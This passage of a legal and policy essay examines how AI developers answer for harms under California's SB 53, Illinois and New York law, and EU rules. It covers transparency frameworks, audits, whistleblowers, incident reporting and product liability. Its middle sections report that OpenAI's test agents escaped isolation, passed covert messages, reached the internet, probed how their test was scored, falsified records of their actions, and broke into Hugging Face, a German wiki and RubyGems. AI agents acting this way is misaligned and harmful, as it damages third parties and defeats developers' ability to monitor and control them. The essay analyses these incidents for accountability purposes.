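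OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

The dispute depends on what kind of document the May framework is. OpenAI's description makes it sound like a guide that shows regulators how existing practices fit the law. If so, assessments under the Preparedness Framework might be enough. But a large developer must follow its published framework and summarise in its transparency report the assessments it carried out under that framework. If the May document is the framework that SB 53 requires, as Nolan and Forlini treat it, then OpenAI's promise to assign tiers is hard to read as mere explanation.

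OpenAI might have assigned the tiers and kept them private. That would be a smaller failing than never doing the assessment, though the company would still owe the public a summary of the results or a note about what it had redacted. Outsiders cannot tell from the system cards whether OpenAI did the assessment. Based on the evidence that Nolan and Forlini present, the Midas Project has the stronger argument about publication. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and only California's attorney general can bring the case.

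The episode is evidence in favour of transparency laws. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the system cards with, and OpenAI would have been under less pressure to reply. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their own rules and only have to follow them afterwards. A developer that promises very little can easily keep its promises, so other companies might respond to OpenAI's trouble by writing vaguer frameworks.

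No one got a full answer. OpenAI described in its statements how its two policies relate, but it didn't explain the missing tiers, and Nolan and Forlini wrote that the reason remained unclear. A company that has given a statement can ignore reporters' further questions.

### The case for "trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the law wasn't meant to satisfy every critic. The fullest defence is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues published with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which legislators who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

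While legislators are still learning about AI, they can require companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices. The law lets developers design those practices themselves because they have much of the technical expertise. Public bodies then check whether the companies' claims are true, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed it as a way to reduce material risks without losing the benefits of innovation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

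If a legislature had fixed a list of required tests in 2023, those tests would miss much of what models can do now. That is a good argument for starting with disclosure. Publication also gives companies a reason to be careful about their claims, since a large developer can face a penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Current law is much weaker on the "verify" half. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue. But no state body has to test a model or examine the evidence behind a company's risk summary. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges part of this weakness and argues that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Its writers are well placed to know, though not all of them are still outsiders.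 Since finishing their work on the report, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

The Carnegie argument is about evidence that helps policymakers decide what to do next. An injured patient may benefit from better laws in a few years, along with everyone else, but wants to know why the company took this risk. Even a perfectly verified risk summary could leave out the reason.

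Some critics would go further and say no report a company writes about itself can count as an answer. The developer chooses which tests to run and how bad a result must be before it counts as dangerous. It also writes the summary, and a reader who doubts the summary cannot see the tests.

The objection is right that transparency reports fall short, but the main problem is that no one is in a position to challenge the developer's account, rather than that the developer wrote it. An answer has to come from the party responsible, and only the developer knows why it released the model. A defendant's testimony is also self-reported, but courts can use it because the opposing lawyer cross-examines the defendant and can demand documents that contradict the story.

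### Auditors whom the developer pays

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction has such a requirement.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of public documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read files on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, assess its internal controls, and describe any material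 deviation, with the explanation and rationale for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general also get a redacted copy.

If this had been in force in Illinois in 2026, an auditor could have asked OpenAI whether it had assigned the missing risk tiers and, if not, why not. The public would probably have been able to read the explanation, unless OpenAI had grounds for redacting it. None of the other public documents comes as close to providing reasons. But the explanation would have come slowly, because a company that released a model just after one audit might not have to explain itself until the next, and could have replaced the model by then.

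The auditor also largely accepts the company's framework as written. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide what level of danger is too high, so a developer with a lax standard can pass its audit by meeting that standard. Because the scheme covers only catastrophic risk, an auditor who found complaints about wrong doses would have no duty under this law to mention them.

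The Illinois General Assembly barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and barred payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that hopes to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient, as has long been the case in financial auditing. Competition for the work might normally help, but Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, since ordinary auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

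Affected people would be better served if a public body chose the auditor and outsiders could submit questions, an arrangement Illinois doesn't provide for. A patients' group could then ask the auditor to find out whether the company had tested dosing intervals, and the auditor could report the answer without giving the patient confidential files or revealing how the model works.

### Employees who know what the report leaves out

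A company's employees may know about problems that an auditor misses, such as a manager removing a bad result from a summary, or nobody running an assessment that the company promised in its framework. SB 53 therefore prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report such problems, and from using contracts to silence them.

Covered employees have fairly strong protection. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to investigate. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees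 to an employee who wins.

But SB 53's special whistleblower protections apply only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tunes the model for pharmacies would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protections covered employees have. It is more accurate for other employees, although California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report violations of SB 53.

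The subject matter is just as narrow, because a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A worker who knew that OpenAI had never assigned its risk tiers could report that as a possible violation, but one who knew that it had ignored a dosing error would have to rely on another law.

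The other states offer whistleblowers less protection than California does. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Illinois protects the same group of employees as California and also lets them report to its emergency management agency. However, the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, which predates the governor's signature, has no equivalent of California's provisions on legal fees and the burden of proof.

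These laws protect employees who report to officials or managers, but don't specifically protect those who go to a journalist or to the patient. There are good reasons for this when the information could help an attacker, but it leaves the injured person dependent on officials to act. In California the employee's report is exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish information about such reports once a year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A patient could read that someone at an AI company had raised a concern without learning that it was about the model that had given the wrong dose.

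## When must a developer disclose an incident, and to whom?

When an AI model harms someone outside the company that made it, that person may not know that AI was involved or who developed it. The developer may have the only records that show this. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents, but the reports go to public authorities, and the person harmed may never see them.

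### What California counts as a critical safety incident

Press accounts tend to reduce SB 53's reporting rule to a single threshold. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that developers must disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The law itself, in AGORA's copy, is more complicated. An event is a "critical safety incident" if it fits any one of four descriptions:

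1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

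The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from the definition of catastrophic risk, so they apply to the second description and, less directly, the fourth. A single injury, such as a broken arm, could be enough under the first or third, and the fourth doesn't require any harm. The list still leaves out a great deal. If a model escapes its developer's control, breaks into another company and copies its files without injuring anyone, the developer has to report it only if the damage is enormous or the model deceived the developer in the process.

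The wrong dose from the pharmacy's assistant wouldn't be reportable either, although it put the patient in hospital. Nobody stole the model's weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model in any ordinary sense, and a mistaken answer isn't a deception.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law doesn't require the form to cover whether the developer had any warning or why it took the risk.

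Members of the public can also file reports, so a business that an AI agent has attacked doesn't have to wait for the developer to file one. The Office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't provide for passing them to the victim, who can't get them through a public records request. From 2027, the Office must write an annual report with only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

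### Shorter deadlines in New York and Europe

Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's financial regulator. Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

The European Union has a much lower threshold. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Code of Practice gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach,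 ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

One patient's hospitalization could therefore be enough to require a report. If the pharmacy's assistant ran on one of these models, the developer might have to report the wrong dose to the AI Office. In California, the developer would have no such duty under SB 53, even if the patient died. But the AI Act's reporting rule doesn't require the developer to tell the patient.

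### How data-breach law treats the people affected

For more than twenty years, California law has required companies to notify each affected resident when an intruder obtains customers' unencrypted personal information from their computers. The notice must explain what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the person can do. The EU's data protection regulation has a similar rule for breaches that pose a high risk to people.

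| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who hears about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent dangers, an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
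| California, data-breach law | An unauthorised person obtains certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days | Each affected resident, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 |
| EU, data protection regulation | A breach of personal data | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for individuals | The data protection authority, and the individuals if the risk to them is high |

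The usual argument for notifying people is that they can then protect themselves, for example by changing a password or watching their bank account. The same is true of AI incidents: a business that learns someone else's agent has been inside its systems can look for damage, and patients who learn they received a wrong dose can check the label before taking the next tablet.

Data-breach law puts the duty to give notice on the company that held the data, because an intruder can hardly be expected to report the breach. But when an AI developer's own agents break in, the developer is identifiable, has records of what they did, and may know more about the breach than the victim does. It would make sense to require the developer to notify any organisation or person its model has harmed, whether or not personal data was involved.

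A developer that sent a notice would still have only begun to answer for the harm. Many data-breach letters contain little more than an apology and some advice, and recipients can't question the company about why it left the data exposed. But someone who doesn't know who caused a harm can't ask for reasons at all, and Hugging Face was in roughly that position in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

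In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Copies of the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

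The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Booth, and two articles about the investigations, Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
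| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an unusually automated attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
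| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses publicly that its models were responsible |

By then Hugging Face had already gone to the police. According to Sabin, the agents had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. MLex (2026) quotes Ian Reynolds, who manages AI policy at Hugging Face, as saying that "no datasets, models or other user records were read". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that some of its agents copied private test data stored on Hugging Face into a public dataset, unless Reynolds wasn't counting that data. If he is right about users' personal information, Hugging Face probably didn't owe its customers a data-breach notice.

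OpenAI went public within a day of connecting its agents to the attack, but 24 days after the alert of 27 June. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and the law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts when one team has seen a warning sign and another hasn't. A company could argue that it discovered nothing until somebody senior connected the signs, but that reading would favour companies whose teams don't talk to each other.

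### Whether the attack was OpenAI's doing

The attack is easier to attribute to a developer than the wrong dose was, because OpenAI trained the models, designed the test, and ran it with weaker safeguards than it uses for its released models. No pharmacy acted as an intermediary, no user had typed a question, and Hugging Face was a bystander.

OpenAI could have foreseen this type of harm, even though it didn't tell its agents to attack anyone and couldn't have known they would choose Hugging Face. Agents that reach the internet without permission while practising cyberattacks may well attack someone, and the obvious precaution is to stop the test until staff understand what is happening.

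Sabin reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded them for it. So the company's own training partly caused the behaviour, though nobody intended it.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That excuse is fair for the sighting in May, when a single team had seen something odd, but weaker for 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the message board and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

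This is the problem of many hands inside one company. Perhaps no one at OpenAI had all the information, but the company as a whole had most of it and could have put it together. Reasonable access to the relevant information is enough on List's account of what makes a company responsible. Blaming whoever was on call on 27 June would be much less fair, because that person may never have heard about the sighting in May.

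### An outside review on the company's terms

OpenAI asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own technical report. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

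OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to cheat on their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test. Some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

OpenAI set the limits of the review, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the sighting in May and everything the agents did inside OpenAI's systems in the week after the attack. Jackson and Ford point out that the researchers also had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had quarantined. The researchers had so much material that they had to give a lot of the analysis to AI, including one of the models involved in the attack.

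The terms also let OpenAI redact from the publication any information that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the review. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

This was better than no review. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data, and gave them over a thousand unedited transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and colleagues say the fuller data made the report much stronger, and they think the exercise sets an excellent precedent.

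As an answer from OpenAI to the people affected, though, the review had a large gap. OpenAI asked the researchers what the agents had done and why. Their scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for repairs, or the claims in its technical report. Hugging Face might reasonably want to know why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, and an explanation of the agents' reasoning doesn't answer that question.

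The researchers had no power to insist, either. They admit in a footnote that their worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have this worry, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

Jackson and Ford call the review's limits "terrifying". They accept that there could be legitimate reasons for some of them, and object mostly that the company under investigation set them. That objection seems right. A narrow scope may well have been sensible for three people with six days, but Hugging Face had no say in setting the limits.

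### Why OpenAI didn't have to report it

OpenAI's disclosures about the break-in were voluntary. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California considered the break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold. New York's law wasn't yet in force.

The state's position is clearly correct for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury and nothing suggests a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is less clear, because it covers models that deceive their developer and requires no injury. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the assessed transcripts. The test measured whether the agents could exploit weaknesses in software, so it is hard to describe as an evaluation designed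 to elicit deception of OpenAI.

The incident may fall outside the fourth description for two reasons. The agents were apparently trying to fool the software that scored their test, which may not count as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The law also requires deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which small falsifications might not do on their own. These arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls. If a developer can say that about an incident and still not have to report it, the fourth description requires little disclosure.

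In Europe the outcome might have been different. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, belongs to a family of models that OpenAI released that month, so the exemption may not cover everything that happened.

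A threshold that waits for injuries misses incidents that could teach regulators how to prevent injuries. Sina's *当AI失控，谁来担责？* (2026), a Chinese translation of an MIT Technology Review article, argues that many cyber incidents that injure nobody may be precursors of ones that do. A high threshold is still defensible, because a state office that received a report every time an agent misbehaved in a test would soon have more than it could read, and some reports might reveal weaknesses that attackers could use.

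Lawmakers in New York and California had considered wider rules. Alex Bores, the New York state representative who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. Booth quotes him blaming lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version that the governor signed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required broader incident reporting and yearly audits, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

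### Hugging Face decides not to sue

Hugging Face could have gone to court for answers and compensation, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the money and resources. The company instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. Delangue told CNN that this didn't mean OpenAI bore no responsibility, and he called the attack a crime.

If OpenAI agreed to such a request, Hugging Face would get redress without any finding of fault. That might be a sensible deal for Hugging Face, but it wouldn't give anyone else an explanation. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, told MIT Technology Review that an incident like this would normally end up in court, where each side can demand the other's documents. When Hugging Face decided not to sue, the public lost one of its few chances to learn why OpenAI's staff didn't act on the warnings. Several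 state attorneys general have since demanded information from OpenAI under other laws.

Hugging Face is a well-known company whose complaints make the news. The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on the platform of Modal Labs, another computing company, and into a user's account on a service that OpenAI didn't name. Someone in either position has as strong a claim to an answer as Hugging Face but is much less likely to get one.

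### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI's prompt disclosure in July looked less impressive by September. Researchers connected with Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, had discovered that OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, an old, mostly quiet wiki written by German software developers. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* reports that the agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits between May and July. The researchers worked only from what the agents had written on the site.

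OpenAI knew about the incident but kept quiet for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. It discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters had written about it, and then said that it and others needed to be more transparent about unintended behaviour by AI. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* quotes the company's denial that its lawyers had discouraged staff from investigating.

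Days later, three of the same researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had very probably attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes free software. RubyGems had noticed the attack on 12 May and stopped new users from signing up while it dealt with hundreds of malicious packages. According to the researchers, four months later OpenAI had still not told RubyGems that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*).

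Willison sees two possibilities and thinks both are bad. Either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face break-in gave it good reason to look, or it found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems.

The second would be a simple failure of answerability, since the victim was a known organisation with an obvious interest in the truth. The first is harder to fix by law. Every reporting deadline in California and Europe starts when the developer learns of an incident, so none of them helps the victims of an incident the developer has overlooked. To help those victims, a law would have to require developers to look for incidents.

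Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had identified multiple other websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions. An OpenAI employee had told Booth in July that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and the researchers who exposed the German case warned that there were probably more. Outsiders can't estimate how many incidents there have been, because they see only those that leave traces on public websites.

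Other developers have reported similar incidents. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. One of its researchers found out from an email the model sent. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' real systems during testing, according to TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*. In September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems in tests before release. Google confirmed in late September that Gemini had broken into other companies' systems.

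While disclosure is voluntary, ranking companies by how many incidents each has admitted would be a mistake, because a developer that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. This is perhaps the best argument for a legal duty to disclose, which would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor their frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve their cybersecurity throughout development. The monitoring would cover incidents in which a model could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's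 confidential information.

This would address part of the problem, since a developer that has to monitor its tests is less likely to overlook an attack. The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits OpenAI's description. The takeover of the German wiki might not, because visitors could edit the site freely and the agents may not have needed to bypass any security or take any secrets. The wiki's operators still lost control of it to thousands of automated edits. As Constantin describes it, the proposal also does not require the developer to notify the organisation its model attacked.

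OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and some people doubted its motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Darren Kimura, a technology executive, thinks stricter rules might help the company keep its lead, because it can absorb costs that smaller competitors can't. The request also let OpenAI present itself to regulators and investors as a supporter of safety a month after its models had hacked another business. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards added great cost and delay to its research.

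Kimura may well be right about the effect. SB 53's duty to report incidents already applies to every frontier developer, including those with too little revenue to count as "large", so a monitoring duty written the same way would also fall on smaller companies. But the requirement could still be a good one even if OpenAI supports it out of self-interest. Hugging Face would have been better off if somebody at OpenAI had been watching the test closely. Legislators could address the worry about competition by making the duty depend on how dangerous a company's tests are.

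OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. When MIT Technology Review's article appeared at the end of September, SB 53 still had the same reporting threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it has no such duty for "critical safety incident".

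## When can an injured person make a developer pay?

Reporting laws provide information to public authorities, but they don't provide compensation to injured people. To get money from the developer, the patient in the pharmacy case would have to sue or credibly threaten to. The patient could argue that the developer was careless, which lawyers call negligence, or that its product was defective. Negligence is usually the harder claim to bring against an AI developer because it depends on what the company knew and did.

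### Proving that a developer was negligent

In American law, an injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. European countries have comparable rules under different names.

Companies generally owe a duty of care to anyone they could foreseeably injure, so a developer that sells its model to pharmacies could hardly deny owing one to patients. This duty is more contested when a user sets out to hurt someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts rarely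 hold one party liable for another's crime, though California has required therapists to protect people their patients seriously threaten. A developer might have a similar duty if its monitoring had flagged the conversation.

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose the model's hundred wrong doses a year injure five patients, at an average cost of $100,000 each. A filter that catches nine in ten of these errors would prevent about $450,000 of harm a year. Omitting the filter looks careless if the filter costs $50,000, but not if it costs $2 million.

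The patient has none of these figures. One wrong answer doesn't reveal the error rate, and the industry has little settled practice against which to compare the developer's conduct. The best evidence would be an internal test that found the error before release, but the patient can usually get that only after a judge has let the case go forward.

Causation is even harder to prove. The patient must show that the injury would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care, which means comparing the real model with a hypothetical one. If the patient argues that the developer tested too little, the developer can reply that more tests would have missed this error too. If the complaint is about warnings, the developer can point out that the pharmacy ignored the one it got. The same question may also produce a different answer next time, so without a saved transcript the patient may struggle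 to prove what the assistant wrote.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This argument is close to the one Matthias made in 2004. Developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

A hospital stay easily counts as damage. But courts usually reject negligence claims for pure financial loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's bad investment advice would normally have to rely on a contract or a consumer protection law.

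### Design defects and missing warnings

American product liability law focuses on the product more than on the company's conduct. It covers manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands, but copies of the same version of a model are normally identical, so claims against developers are mostly about design or warnings.

In many states, a person who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. An engineer can tell a jury how to build a stronger fuel tank, but it is much harder to say how a developer should have trained a model so that it never confused a week with a day. It is easier to propose changes to the software around the model, such as making it look up doses in a drug database or refuse to answer. California's rules are more generous to the injured person. Once that person shows that the design caused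 the harm, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The patient might also argue that the developer failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably be too vague to prompt anyone to check the dosing interval. The developer would argue that it warned the pharmacy, and that drug manufacturers are usually allowed to warn the doctor instead of the patient. Courts accept warnings to doctors because doctors use them to make decisions for their patients, so the comparison is weak if the developer knew that no professional would read the AI's replies.

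The model is only a component of the pharmacy's assistant. A component's maker is generally liable if the component itself was defective or if the maker played a large part in integrating it into the finished product. This rule helps a developer if a customer used its general-purpose model for a medical purpose the developer had advised against, but it does little for a developer that marketed the model to pharmacies.

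Another, older obstacle is a 1991 ruling that the ideas in a book are not a product. Two people who relied on a reference book about mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A wrong dose from an assistant resembles the book's error because it is a false statement that someone believed. But the assistant is answering one patient's question, which makes it more like a tool, and the patient can reasonably argue that the tool malfunctioned.

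### Paying without being to blame

Product liability is often strict, so a developer may have to pay an injured person even if no one behaved badly. In those cases, a judgment against the developer establishes only that its product was defective and hurt someone.

The usual justification for strict liability is that the developer can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers, while an injured patient has nobody to pass the cost to. Courts also don't have to decide how much testing was enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes further in its preamble, calling liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technology.

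A serious objection to strict liability is that the developer pays for the harm its model causes but receives nothing for the harm it prevents. Suppose pharmacists working alone would have made three hundred dosing errors a year, and the model makes a hundred. The developer would have to pay for those hundred errors, even though patients as a group are safer. It might withdraw from medicine as a result. Usually it could raise its price instead, and pharmacies should be willing to pay more if the model saves them money and reduces errors. The objection is stronger when the service is free, because the developer can't cover its liability by raising the price.

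Product liability is less strict than its name suggests, because someone still has to decide whether the product was defective. Weighing a design's risks against its benefits is much like applying Hand's formula for negligence. A model isn't defective just because it makes some mistakes. If it were, every AI developer would in effect insure everyone against its model's errors.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

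The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A model already on sale generally stays under the old law, but the new law treats it as a new product if an update substantially modifies it.

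Under the directive, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The preamble lists AI systems as an example of software, but it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. That exclusion could decide the pharmacy case. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

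The assistant's "once a day" error seems different from the newspaper's mistake, though a developer could argue otherwise. The newspaper printed a fixed text, whereas the assistant's software generated the error as it ran, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". The newspaper case would be much closer if the assistant had only displayed a misprinted leaflet. No European court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot's answer, so the question remains open.

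#### Who counts as the manufacturer

Whoever develops a product, or sells it under their own name, is its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand therefore takes on a manufacturer's liability. A pharmacy that built its own assistant would be a manufacturer, and the model's developer would be liable too if a defective component it supplied made the assistant defective. The patient could then claim the full amount from either.

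If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the company that imported the product or, in some cases, against the developer's representative in the EU. A pharmacy that substantially modified a finished assistant without the manufacturer's involvement would become a manufacturer itself. The component's maker has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

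Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A volunteer whose code ends up in the assistant would owe nothing, but a company that built that code into a commercial product could be liable for its defects.

#### Getting the evidence

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the transcript and hospital records, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its dosing tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in a form the patient can understand.

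Courts must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If a court has found a defect and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. An overdose that follows a wrong answer about dosage would fit this description well.

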